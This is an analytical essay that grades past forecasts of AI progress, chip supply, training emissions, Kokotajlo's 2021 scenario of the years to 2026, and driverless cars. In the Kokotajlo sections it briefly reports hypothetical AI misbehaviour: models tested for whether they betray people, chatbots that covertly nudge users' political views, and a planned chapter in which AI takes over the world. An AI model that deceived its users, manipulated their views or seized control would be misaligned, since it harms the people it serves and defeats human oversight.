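|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
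| 2021 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2022 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 14 | 2 | 9 |

The 2020 edition correctly predicted that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm. The companies called off the deal in February 2022. The 2022 edition predicted that one of the big American technology companies would invest more than $1 billion in a company working on artificial general intelligence or open-source AI. Microsoft, already an investor in OpenAI, invested another $10 billion in the company in January 2023.

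The State of AI Report's 2021 edition did worse on chips. It predicted that ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, would reach a market value of $500 billion within a year, but ASML was worth about $165 billion in October 2022. It also predicted that a large company would buy at least one of five AI chip start-ups, but none did. The report says most of its misses are errors of timing.

A hit rate of 56% would be respectable for specific events within a year, but some of the grades are generous. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*, which lists every past prediction with its grade, counts these three as right:

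- Small image classifiers would match the best existing accuracy with a tenth of the parameters. The cited model had about a fifth of the parameters and was less accurate.
- Someone would build a model with 10 trillion parameters. Microsoft had demonstrated that it could train models of up to 32 trillion, which is not the same as producing a finished one.
- Software agents using a particular kind of model would surpass people in rich game environments. The stated evidence is that two projects "make progress in this direction".

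One grade looks too harsh. The 2022 edition predicted that Nvidia would announce a strategic relationship with an organisation working on artificial general intelligence, and the next edition graded this only partly right because Nvidia had invested in several such organisations. If we mark the three generously graded predictions wrong and this one right, the total falls from 14 to 12 out of 25.

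A grader can also change the question or the evidence. The State of AI Report says it never edits a prediction's wording, but according to its own list, the 2024 edition broadened a 2023 prediction, about a large AI company acquiring a chip company, to "acquires or builds" and then marked it right. Another prediction was that investors would put more than $100 million into organisations dedicated to AI alignment. In the list, the evidence is Anthropic's fundraising of up to $4 billion in September 2023, while State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* cites the $450 million Anthropic raised that May. Both sums are large enough, but Anthropic mainly develops AI models, so an outside grader might not have counted it.

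Some of the predictions were risky. In Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020), the median forecast from 31 outsiders was that four of the eight would be judged true, and five were.

### The chip shortage of 2021

A global chip shortage began at the end of 2020. *This is how the global chip shortage will end* (Barrett, 2021) describes how people working from home bought more electronics while Chinese phone makers stockpiled chips because of American sanctions. Carmakers had cancelled their orders, expecting a long slump, and had to wait behind other buyers when sales recovered. Executives soon began to predict when supply would catch up with demand. The table lists forecasts from Barrett, SiliconANGLE (2021) and TechRadar's *Intel CEO again warns that chip shortage will last until 2023* (2021).

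| When | Who | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | C.C. Wei, TSMC | Shortages into 2022, more capacity by 2023 |
| May 2021 | Pat Gelsinger, Intel | A "couple of years" |
| May 2021 | Infineon, a German chipmaker | Supply meets demand in 2023 |
| September 2021 | Lisa Su, AMD | Easing in the second half of 2022 |
| Late 2021 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Demand far above supply throughout 2022 |
| 2022 | Pat Gelsinger, Intel | Shortage lasts into 2024 |

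Su's prediction was the closest. An index of chip inventories from the research firm Gartner (2023) showed a moderate surplus by the last quarter of 2022. Gelsinger had moved his date later because the shortage had spread to the machines that new factories needed, as Gizmodo reported. The change made his forecast less accurate, as the surplus appeared only months afterward.

Su had expected new factories, about 20 in 2021 and a similar number in 2022, to ease the shortage, according to 3DTested's *AMD CEO*. Some of that capacity probably helped. But Gartner attributes the surplus to a sharp fall in demand for computers, phones and other electronics, and several of the large plants that chipmakers had announced for the United States and Europe were not due to open until after the shortage ended. Su was therefore right about the date, but partly for the wrong reason. The slump was worst for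 memory chips. In January 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that Samsung and its rivals were losing money on every memory chip they made and that inventories had more than tripled, to three or four months' supply.

### Packaging and memory

The industry-wide surplus did not extend to everything an AI chip needs. A processor has to read a model's parameters from memory, and ordinary memory can't supply them fast enough. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory, made of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Joining the processor and memory in a single unit is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is called CoWoS. Packaging requires its own production lines, so a shortage of it can delay deliveries even when the chips are ready, as Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers* explains.

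Demand for packaging grows faster than the number of AI chips because the packages are getting bigger. TSMC makes packages with a base 5.5 times the largest area that a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure. It plans a base 14 times that area for 2028, with room for up to 20 stacks of memory, according to *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026). Each larger package takes up about 2.5 times as much packaging capacity as a current one.

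Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026) cites a Taiwanese newspaper's report that TSMC's packaging capacity will exceed 130,000 units a month in 2026 and 200,000 in 2027. Capacity would grow by about half, so if every customer moved to the largest package, TSMC could deliver fewer packages than it does today.

Packaging was still scarce in October 2026. According to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026), TSMC said that demand for its CoWoS packaging remained strong. The company was reportedly preparing to raise the price by 10–20%. The IEA's 2026 analysis describes a shortage of high-bandwidth memory that had developed over the previous six months and would probably last until at least the end of 2027. The memory industry had gone from a record glut to a shortage in about three years. TSMC has nearly 20 factories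 under construction, but new processor factories don't help much if packaging or memory is the bottleneck. The executives of 2021 were forecasting the supply of chips in general, so even the accurate forecasts gave little information about which parts AI would run short of.

### Patterson's forecast of a smaller carbon footprint

In 2022 researchers at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, predicted that total carbon emissions from training would level off and then fall during the 2020s if everyone in machine learning adopted four practices. The title of their paper, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), leaves out that condition.

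| Practice | Claimed saving | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient models, such as those that use only some of their parameters at a time | 5 to 10 times less computation | Many developers adopted them |
| Processors designed for machine learning | 2 to 5 times less energy | Standard for large models |
| Efficient cloud data centres | 1.4 to 2 times less energy | Largely met at the frontier |
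| Locations with clean electricity | 5 to 10 times lower emissions | Failed for Grok 4 |

Multiplying the upper ends of the first three ranges gives a 100-fold saving in energy, and including the fourth gives a 1,000-fold saving in emissions. To support these figures, Patterson and colleagues compare training a 2017 translation model on the hardware of the time in an average data centre with training an equally good model in 2021 using all four practices. The 2021 training used 83 times less energy and caused 747 times lower emissions.

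They had good reason to distrust gloomier forecasts. A widely cited 2019 study estimated that one search for a better model design emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide; the true figure was 3.2. The study assumed less efficient hardware and data centres than Google's, which inflated the estimate fivefold, and mistook tests on a small task for full-sized ones, which inflated it about another 19-fold. Other writers took the estimate for this one-off search as the emissions from training a single model, which overstated them about 120,000-fold. A 2021 article extrapolated to a future model that would cost $100 billion to train and emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month. No model has come close to either figure.

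But the example of the translation model holds quality fixed. Total emissions depend on what developers choose to train next, and they didn't keep training models of the same quality. Some teams in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made the same mistake about costs. Emissions can fall for a fixed task, though. *Counting Carbon* (2023), which examined 95 models from nine years, found that emissions from training translation models had peaked in 2019 and that there was no consistent rise for individual tasks.

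The other main evidence was that machine learning's share of Google's energy use held steady at 10–15%, measured during one week of April in 2019, 2020 and 2021. Google's total energy use was growing, so the amount used for machine learning was growing too. Patterson and colleagues thought budgets might also have encouraged efficiency, but budgets then grew enormously. They also gave developers little reason to save electricity in particular, since Cottier and colleagues found that energy made up only 2–6% of the cost of developing four large models.

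### Less energy per computation, more energy in total

We can check the forecast by comparing GPT-3 with Grok 4. By Patterson and colleagues' figures, training GPT-3 used 1.3 gigawatt-hours of energy, about 0.012% of the 10.8 terawatt-hours Microsoft used in 2020. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours, about 240 times as much. Since the compute rose 1,600-fold, the energy used per operation fell by a factor of nearly seven.

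Emissions rose slightly faster than energy use. Training GPT-3 emitted about 560 tonnes of carbon dioxide, using electricity about as clean as the average for American data centres. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 emitted 154,000 tonnes. The data centre that trained Grok 4 ran mainly on mobile gas turbines, which emit 0.49 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. Patterson and colleagues' example of good practice was a Google data centre in Oklahoma with a figure of 0.088. If Grok 4 had used electricity that clean, its training would have emitted about 27,000 tonnes, still almost 50 times as much as GPT-3's.

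The failure to use clean electricity therefore explains only part of the rise. Patterson and colleagues' forecast also depended on efficiency improving faster than training compute grew. They didn't list this condition, and its failure mattered more. Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 are uncertain and cover only one model, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds to reverse the result. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025), a broader study, similarly finds that efficiency measures have failed to curb the impact of training. It adds that replacing hardware often, which saves electricity, increases emissions from manufacturing. Patterson and colleagues had left manufacturing out, although they thought it was probably the bigger climate problem.

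Emissions from training could still fall by 2030, but clean power is getting harder to obtain quickly. American developers who face long waits for a grid connection are planning their own gas-fired plants, and the IEA estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation may be powering data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

Patterson and colleagues also cited an estimate that the energy use of the world's data centres rose by only 6% between 2010 and 2018, while their computing capacity rose by 550%. The IEA's figures show much faster growth in electricity use since then, from about 415 TWh in 2024 to 485 TWh in 2025, a rise of 17% in one year. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* compares this with a 3% rise in the world's total electricity demand. These totals include ordinary computing and the running of AI models as well as training, so they aren't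 a direct test of the training forecast. But consumption by data centres that specialise in AI rose by 50% in 2025.

Energy use rose even though the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. The IEA calculates that answering all the world's internet searches with simple AI text replies would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use. Generating video, or having an agent do a long task, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple reply. If the energy for every kind of task falls tenfold, but a user switches from simple questions to jobs that need 100 times as much, that user's consumption rises tenfold with the same number of requests. The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, nearly twice as much as in 2025.

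## Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years to 2026

On 6 August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, published *What 2026 looks like*, a story about the next five years of AI. He wanted to describe how models, companies, politics and public opinion would develop together, rather than extrapolate a single quantity such as training compute. He wrote the history of 2022 that seemed most plausible to him, assumed it had happened, then wrote the most plausible history of 2023. He repeated this up to 2026 and planned to continue until the story reached extinction, utopia or some other ending.

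Kokotajlo often settled for details he found implausible because he couldn't think of anything better. He expected real events to diverge from the story quickly, and he challenged anyone who criticized him for this to produce a story they had written in 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate.

Choosing the most plausible next step each time also tends to leave out surprises. If every year has a 30% chance of a major surprise, the most likely version of each year has none, but the chance of five years in a row without one is only 17%. One reader suggested that the length of the steps could also affect the pace, since someone who wrote in two-year steps might spread much the same events over twice as long.

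### The story year by year

In the scenario's 2022, the big AI companies have models about the size of GPT-3 that also learn from images. Many are chatbots, which people pay for because they are fun, though intellectuals find them shallow. Programmers start to build "bureaucracies", in which several copies of a model handle different parts of a job, such as finding a product, comparing prices and buying it.

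In the scenario, by 2023 the largest models have half a trillion parameters and cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, but revenue covers the training cost within about a year. The hype is enormous, although most of the new apps don't work yet. Driverless cars seem no closer.

In the scenario's 2024, companies refine their models instead of training bigger ones, so the largest training run is still about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The hype fades, new factories ease the chip shortage, and the United States and China fight over chips through export controls and tariffs. Models generate notes as they work through a problem, but they drift off task. Governments, political campaigns and technology companies use AI for propaganda and censorship.

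In the scenario, an AI system matches human experts in 2025 at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation and betrayal. Developers now focus on letting models run longer before they answer. Safety researchers set traps to test whether models will betray people, but the results can support almost any conclusion.

In the scenario, AI assistants finally become useful in 2026, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly. The stock market soars and chips run short again, but the world economy grows no faster than before. The internet has split into four territories, controlled by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin.

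### A quick grading in 2025

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) scores 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 for correctness and difficulty, using the rubric that Arb applied to predictions by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. The last column of the table gives the mean correctness, calculated from the counts, on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Mean correctness |
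|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 1.13 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 1.34 |

The published totals are 8 partly right and 6 wrong, which leaves out two claims. The grader first found 33 claims and then noticed two more, so these totals probably predate the addition. The published mean correctness of 1.43 is also slightly higher than the yearly counts imply.

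The mean of correctness multiplied by difficulty was 3.37 out of 10. Dividing this by the mean correctness, 1.43, gives the average difficulty of the claims, weighted by how correct they were. It is about 2.4, between "expert consensus" and "speculative but on trend". Every claim the grader marked wrong had a difficulty of at least 3. Kokotajlo therefore earned much of his score on fairly predictable claims. The same calculation gives 3.0 for Asimov, who was right less often but made harder predictions, looking 36 years ahead on average.

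The grader spent about an hour on the marks, or less than two minutes per claim, and relied mostly on intuition. Eli Lifland, who later wrote the *AI 2027* scenario with Kokotajlo and others, commented on the first version but didn't check every mark carefully. The claims vary a lot in importance, but "The hype is building" counts as much as a figure for training compute. The grader also gave separate marks for the absence of bigger models in 2024 and for the compute figure that Kokotajlo derived from it.

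Even if we count every partly right claim as wrong, 54% of the claims were right, which is a lot for a story that Kokotajlo expected to fail quickly. But another person grading the claims could easily change several marks, and at least one reader disagreed with the mark for fading hype, so the figures are too rough to rank Kokotajlo against other forecasters.

### Revenue and training runs

The claim that revenue would soon repay training costs impressed the grader most. OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $2 billion by the end of 2023, according to Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Kokotajlo for the magazine Asterisk. That is 50 times the estimated $40 million cost of training GPT-4, and more than twice what it would have cost to buy all the hardware for the training. Repaying one training run doesn't make a company profitable,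 though. Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* describes OpenAI as far from profitable even with annualised revenue above $20 billion.

Kokotajlo expected the largest models of 2023 to cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which was too high. Even at cloud rental prices, GPT-4's training probably cost less than $100 million. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland list "$100 million training runs" among the scenario's successes, but that figure is lower than the one he originally predicted.

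Kokotajlo's forecast of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP was very good. Llama 3.1, from 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and GPT-4.5, from early 2025, took about 6.4 × 10²⁵. Doubling GPT-3's compute every six months would have given roughly 10²⁶ by mid-2024, so his forecast was closer for that year than the most accurate simple trend.

His forecast of model size was good too, at least at first. OpenAI's scaling laws implied that a model trained with that much compute should have about 7 trillion parameters. The Chinchilla rule, which DeepMind published seven months after the scenario, gives about 650 billion, close to Kokotajlo's half a trillion. But the scenario also says that models already have trillions of parameters in 2025, which contradicts its claim that nobody trained anything substantially bigger in 2024, so we shouldn't credit him for both sizes. Commenters on *Reevaluating AI 2027* discuss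 estimates of up to several trillion parameters for recent models, but the developers haven't confirmed them.

He also wrote that by 2025 a training run that would have cost $1 billion in 2020 would cost $10 million, because algorithms and computing would each have become ten times as efficient. He based this on Cotra's forecasts but assumed somewhat faster progress. GPT-3's developers got about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations per dollar and Grok 4's got about 10¹⁸, a 15-fold improvement, so his forecast for computing was close. But at the estimated rate of threefold progress a year, algorithms would have become 243 times as efficient over five years, which makes his forecast for algorithms too low by a factor of 24. Most of that error came from Cotra's forecasts.

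### From notes to agents

Kokotajlo told Collier that he had asked what people would do next with the technology they had. A model that predicts text can also generate it, so it can be turned into a chatbot. A chatbot can write out intermediate steps to reach better answers, and then several models can divide up a job and check each other's work. He predicted this order correctly, though he thinks he was lucky with the exact years.

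Kokotajlo expected the models' notes to disappoint people in 2024 and longer reasoning to become the main approach in 2025. OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, so he expected this shift slightly too late. He was only half right that developers would lose interest in size, because training Grok 4 in 2025 took about ten times as much compute as his figure for 2024.

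AI agents arrived roughly when Kokotajlo predicted. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* cites annualised revenue of more than $500 million for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by September 2025.

But Kokotajlo was wrong about how developers would build agents. He thought they would combine language models with the game-playing programs of the 2010s and train the result on games, starting with Diplomacy. Instead, developers trained models on mathematics, programming and web research. Meta's Diplomacy program, Cicero, appeared in 2022, three years before the Diplomacy program in his scenario, and had little to do with later agents. Cicero played anonymously, and Kokotajlo recalls that its developers thought people could trick it if they knew it was a machine.

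In Kokotajlo's scenario, the AI assistants of 2026 also play video games with their users. He now says he should have done rough calculations about the business. To play most games, a model has to process a constant stream of images, which is expensive, and few people would pay much more for a chatbot that could play Minecraft. Models are also still not very good at games. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, but took about 112,000 steps.

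### Chips and hype

In the scenario, the chip shortage eases in 2024 because the industry has had time to build factories, not because demand has fallen. The general chip shortage had already ended in late 2022, mostly because demand fell, but AI chips remained scarce. The grader counted seven new factories between 2022 and 2024, of which three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI and none could make the most advanced ones. Kokotajlo agrees that he overestimated how fast companies could build factories.

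Collier suggests that people who expect fast AI progress generally underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo rejects this because he hadn't predicted robots everywhere and, if anything, had underestimated how widely people would use AI. One error about factories isn't enough evidence to show which of them is right.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* treats the forecast of a chip conflict with China as two years late because the United States restricted exports in late 2022. That seems harsh, since Kokotajlo predicted only that the conflict would be in full swing by 2024, which was true.

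The forecast of fading hype was less accurate. Kokotajlo thought chatbots would have reached most of their potential users by 2024 and that growth would slow. Instead, OpenAI's annualised revenue grew about tenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. He also expected chatbots to be used for entertainment until assistants started to work in 2026, but people found practical uses for chatbots much sooner.

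### Propaganda and the split internet

The scenario devotes more space to propaganda than to any technical subject. Political campaigns in 2024 train models to write text that moves poll respondents towards an opinion, and chatbots learn to nudge users towards approved views. By 2026 most people stay within one of the four territories. Religious conservatives in America have their own email program, social network and payment processor, all running on outdated AI.

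The internet hasn't split as it does in the scenario. Truth Social, Gab and Bluesky attract people with particular politics, but Kokotajlo points out that many left-wing users stayed on Twitter after Elon Musk bought it. Collier adds that AI causes the split in the scenario, whereas people moved to these sites for other reasons.

The claim that AI propaganda would become powerful is harder to grade. Astral Codex Ten says this didn't happen. Kokotajlo says he basically missed, but he also thinks the effect could be anything from negligible to as large as he forecast, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. The forecast can't get credit on this evidence, since the visible events he described didn't happen and nobody has shown that the hidden ones did.

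He offers several reasons for the error. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to be using moderation to favour the left, and he assumed that they would keep doing so with better tools. That became unfashionable, and some companies moved to the right or tried to stay neutral. Training a chatbot to change people's politics is also technically difficult, because the company would have to measure whether each user's views had changed. Collier thinks it is also hard to give a model strong political views, because most models learn from similar texts and end up with similar opinions. Kokotajlo replies that a sensible company would use a slight tilt that outsiders wouldn't notice, though he doubts that any company is doing this.

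Kokotajlo forecast both propaganda and reasoning models by asking what people could do with the technology and assuming they would do it. This method worked better when companies could make money from the result. Persuading voters in secret carries political and legal risks that selling a better programming assistant doesn't.

### The claims for 2025 and 2026

The 2025 grading stopped at 2024. The table compares the main later claims with events up to October 2026.

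| Claim | Year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Models reason for longer before answering | 2025 | Right, though it began in 2024 |
| AI matches experts at Diplomacy | 2025 | Happened in 2022, against players who didn't know |
| Safety tests give confusing results | 2025 | Right |
| A popular post on the forum LessWrong is mostly AI-written | 2025 | Kokotajlo knows of none |
| AI assistants do useful work | 2026 | Right |
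| Hundreds of millions talk to chatbots | 2026 | Right, but probably too low |
| Assistants play video games with users | 2026 | Wrong |
| A new chip shortage | 2026 | Right for memory; AI chips had been scarce throughout |
| World economic growth hasn't accelerated | 2026 | No full-year figures yet |
| Four separate internets | 2026 | Wrong |
| Chatbots talk freely about their feelings | 2026 | Partly right |

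Kokotajlo expected companies to train chatbots to deny having feelings, then drop the denials because users would find them boring. Companies did begin with denials, and Anthropic has since moved away from them. But Collier thinks Anthropic did so out of conviction, and Kokotajlo accepts that he probably gave too much weight to market forces. He had also reversed the forecast in October 2023, when he wrote that a few large companies would manage to stop their best models from discussing the subject, so he can't claim credit for both versions.

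### Did the technical claims do better?

From skimming the list, the grader had the impression that Kokotajlo's technical claims were more accurate than his claims about society. The later claims broadly fit this pattern, and Arb found it in Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein too. But the 2025 grading is poor evidence for it, because most of the claims about propaganda and censorship are in the 2024 chapter. Five of the seven wrong claims are about 2024, and we can't tell from the counts whether they were wrong because they were about society or because they were the longest-range predictions.

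Kokotajlo was good at predicting what AI companies would build and sell, and much worse at predicting how politics and the public would respond. His technical claims were not always more accurate than his claims about society. His claims about revenue, the chip conflict and the number of chatbot users all concerned society and did well, while his technical claim that games would lead to agents failed.

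Kokotajlo's technical forecasts for 2022 were slightly too fast, as he admitted at the time. When his technical forecasts for later years were wrong, they were mostly too slow. But he overestimated some of AI's effects on society, and the propaganda and split internet he expected largely didn't come.

### How much one good scenario should count

Kokotajlo said in advance that the story would go wrong, so it would be unfair to call him overconfident. If we excuse his errors for that reason, we should also be careful about giving him credit for what he got right. He gave no probabilities, so we can't calculate a Brier score or test his calibration. We can still compare the story with what other people expected at the time, a comparison he invited when he challenged his critics.

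By that standard it was impressive. A year later, most of the AI researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey still thought AI was years away from doing things that ChatGPT did within months. But Kokotajlo recalls that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic thought the scenario seemed about right when it came out. Its success may therefore be better evidence that people close to the leading laboratories understood where language models were going than that Kokotajlo is exceptionally good at forecasting.

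Selection also makes it harder to infer a forecaster's skill from one accurate story. Suppose one forecaster in ten is exceptional and would write a story this accurate half the time, while an ordinary well-informed person would do so one time in ten. If we pick a forecaster in advance and their story turns out to be this accurate, the chance that they are exceptional rises from 10% to 36%. But if ten ordinary people each write a story, there is a 65% chance that at least one will be this accurate, and people will remember that one.

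Less famous forecasts from the period had mixed results. *What 2025 looks like*, a 2023 scenario in the same style, has GPT-6 by the end of 2025, but OpenAI's latest models were still in the GPT-5 series then. In *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025), another forecaster gives themselves a D− for expecting AI to pass for human in ten-minute conversations several years too early. Kokotajlo has said that he kept writing scenarios after 2021, but they are private, so nobody can grade them.

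Scenarios can also be useful without being accurate. Kokotajlo told Collier that writing out each step sometimes shows that a future is more plausible than it seemed, or that it is inconsistent. He only began to wonder what chatbots would say about themselves when he reached that part of the story. He recommends scenarios as a complement to forecasts with probabilities.

The published story also stops before its most drastic part, an unfinished chapter on 2027 in which, Kokotajlo later explained, AI takes over the world. He said his median date for human-level AI had been around 2029. He thought that many readers who expected such AI to be decades away had found the years to 2026 plausible without seeing where they led. The scenario's record so far covers only years when AI was still a commercial product under human control. When Collier asked how much its success should raise her trust in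 *AI 2027*, which predicts that AI will soon speed up its own development, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either."

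## Predictions about driverless cars and AI at work

In Kokotajlo's scenario, driverless cars seemed no closer in 2023, but many companies had promised far more. The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a chart of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, counts none of them as fulfilled. People disagree about what counts as a car carrying passengers with nobody driving, which makes such predictions harder to grade.

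### Musk's promises for Tesla

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has made dated predictions about self-driving Teslas every year since 2013. The table shows the main ones from 2019 to 2022. A level-five car can drive itself anywhere and in any conditions, while a level-four car can do so only in certain areas or weather.

| When and where | Musk's words | Deadline | What happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
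| February 2019, podcast | Full self-driving complete: "That is not a question mark" | 2019 | Drivers still had to supervise |
| April 2019, investor event | "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road" | 2020 | No robotaxis |
| April 2020, Twitter | Robotaxi functionality "still looking good for this year" | 2020 | No robotaxis |
| July 2020, Shanghai conference | "the basic functionality for level five autonomy complete this year" | 2020 | Drivers still had to supervise |
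| January 2021, earnings call | "the car will drive itself for the reliability in excess of a human" | 2021 | Drivers still had to supervise |
| April 2022, earnings call | Matching or exceeding people: "I think we will achieve that this year" | 2022 | Drivers still had to supervise |
| August 2022, Norwegian conference | Self-driving "in wide release at least in the U.S." | 2022 | Wide release of a supervised version |

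The last prediction came true only if "self-driving" includes a system that the driver has to watch. In November 2022, Tesla opened the test version of such a system to every North American owner who had paid for it.

Musk gave no probabilities, but "for sure" and "highly confident" (his phrase in January 2021) suggest at least 90%, which gives a Brier score of 0.81 or worse for each miss. The six misses have a common cause, so they are weaker evidence than unrelated errors would be. But Musk could see each year that his last forecast had failed, and he kept predicting success within about a year.

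He sometimes added that regulators might cause delays. Regulatory delays can't explain the misses, because Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020.

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. According to The Standard's *Musk's Tesla revenue beats estimates as deliveries rebound, energy storage grows* (2026), Tesla launched rides without a monitor in Dallas and Houston in April 2026 and in three Florida cities in July. Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026) reported that Tesla had roughly 50 robotaxis in Austin in June, compared with more than 250 for Waymo.

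By 17 November 2026, Tesla had registered 1,507 vehicles for driverless operation in Texas, 186 more than Waymo, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). Some may not be carrying passengers yet, but even if all of them were, Tesla's Texas fleet would be about 0.15% of the million robotaxis that Musk had expected to be on the road in 2020. Most of that million were supposed to be customers' own cars, which would earn money while their owners weren't using them. At Tesla's October 2026 earnings call, an executive said the first customers' cars would join the network around the second quarter of 2027, according to MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026).

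Most of Tesla's self-driving business is still software that a person has to supervise. 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, reports 1.74 million active subscriptions to this software, 67% more than a year earlier. Musk's robotaxis now exist, but they came more than five years late and in far smaller numbers than he predicted.

### Waymo and the forecasts of a stall

Other forecasts were too pessimistic about driverless cars. Argo AI, a self-driving company backed by Ford and Volkswagen, closed in October 2022, and Ford's chief executive said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off. A year later General Motors suspended its robotaxi company, Cruise, after one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. General Motors disbanded Cruise in December 2024.

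In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* treated the removal of robotaxis from the streets as vindicating the sceptics. It also quoted Brooks's warning that another "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding, might be imminent.

Waymo kept expanding, from three cities at the end of 2024 to five at the end of 2025 and 14 by September 2026, when it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). State data show 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California that month, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reports that Tesla had driven one million miles without a monitor by early September, compared with more than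 200 million for Waymo.

People who thought the industry had stalled were generalising from companies that had failed, while Waymo, the most important one, was still expanding. But Ford's chief executive was talking about profitable vehicles, and he may yet be right. Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive in California. Brooks puts the company's annualised revenue at about $350 million at the end of 2025, after it had raised $5.6 billion to expand.

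### How Brooks grades himself

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and he has promised to review them every January until 2050. They are older than most of the forecasts discussed here, but few others have been graded publicly so often. In each, he predicts that something will happen no earlier than a given year, by a given year, or not in his lifetime, which he defines as before 2050.

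In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, Brooks settled seven more predictions before their dates because he considered the outcomes certain. That left 19 open, none due before 2030. He had said in January that his predictions had held up pretty well but he had been a little too optimistic overall, although many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic.

The wording of Brooks's predictions helps his record. A "no earlier than" prediction is correct if the event happens later or never happens. For example, he predicted that electric cars wouldn't reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%, so he counts the prediction as correct, while admitting that the date was probably wildly optimistic. Only a prediction with a "by" date can show that he expected something too soon. He predicted that a major city would ban human drivers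 from a sizeable area no earlier than 2027 and by 2031. He has marked the 2027 part correct and thinks the 2031 part is in grave danger of being wrong.

Brooks's most disputed prediction is that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He accepts that Waymo's service in San Francisco looks and feels like such a service, eight years early. But he stops short of marking himself wrong and puts the prediction in a category called "hemming and hawing", which he added in 2025 for things that appear to have happened but don't work as their makers promised. Waymo's cars can get help from remote staff, and he says this is believed to happen every few miles. He also finds the cars less flexible than human drivers about where they stop.

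In *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a Hacker News discussion that calvinfo started, a reader called bhelkey accused him of "rules lawyering". Bhelkey pointed out that Waymo had reported about 10,000 miles per disengagement in California in 2024, and thought that a car that needs so little intervention should count as self-driving.

The two figures measure different things. A disengagement means someone takes over the driving, whereas a remote worker may only tell the car which way to turn while it drives itself. Brooks could therefore be right about how often the cars request help, but that would not show that people drive them.

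His later grading also weakens his case. In mid-2026, he decided to count services with remote helpers as driverless taxis when grading another prediction, that such taxis wouldn't reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. If he applied the same rule to the San Francisco service, the 2032 prediction would be wrong, unless the service's limits on stopping places still disqualified it.

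Brooks's prediction about 50 cities will probably come true, though less easily than he thought. He assumed that Waymo would finish 2026 with ten cities and need to grow fivefold in a year. From 14 cities, it needs to grow 3.6-fold, and it grew 2.8-fold in the first eight months of 2026.

### Altman's five years

In his March 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything", Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that within five years "computer programs that can think" would "read legal documents and give medical advice", and that within ten years they would do assembly-line work and perhaps become companions. In an online discussion that month, Indie Hackers' *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), one reader quoted the passage and said that predictions of sweeping social change are always a bit hard to believe.

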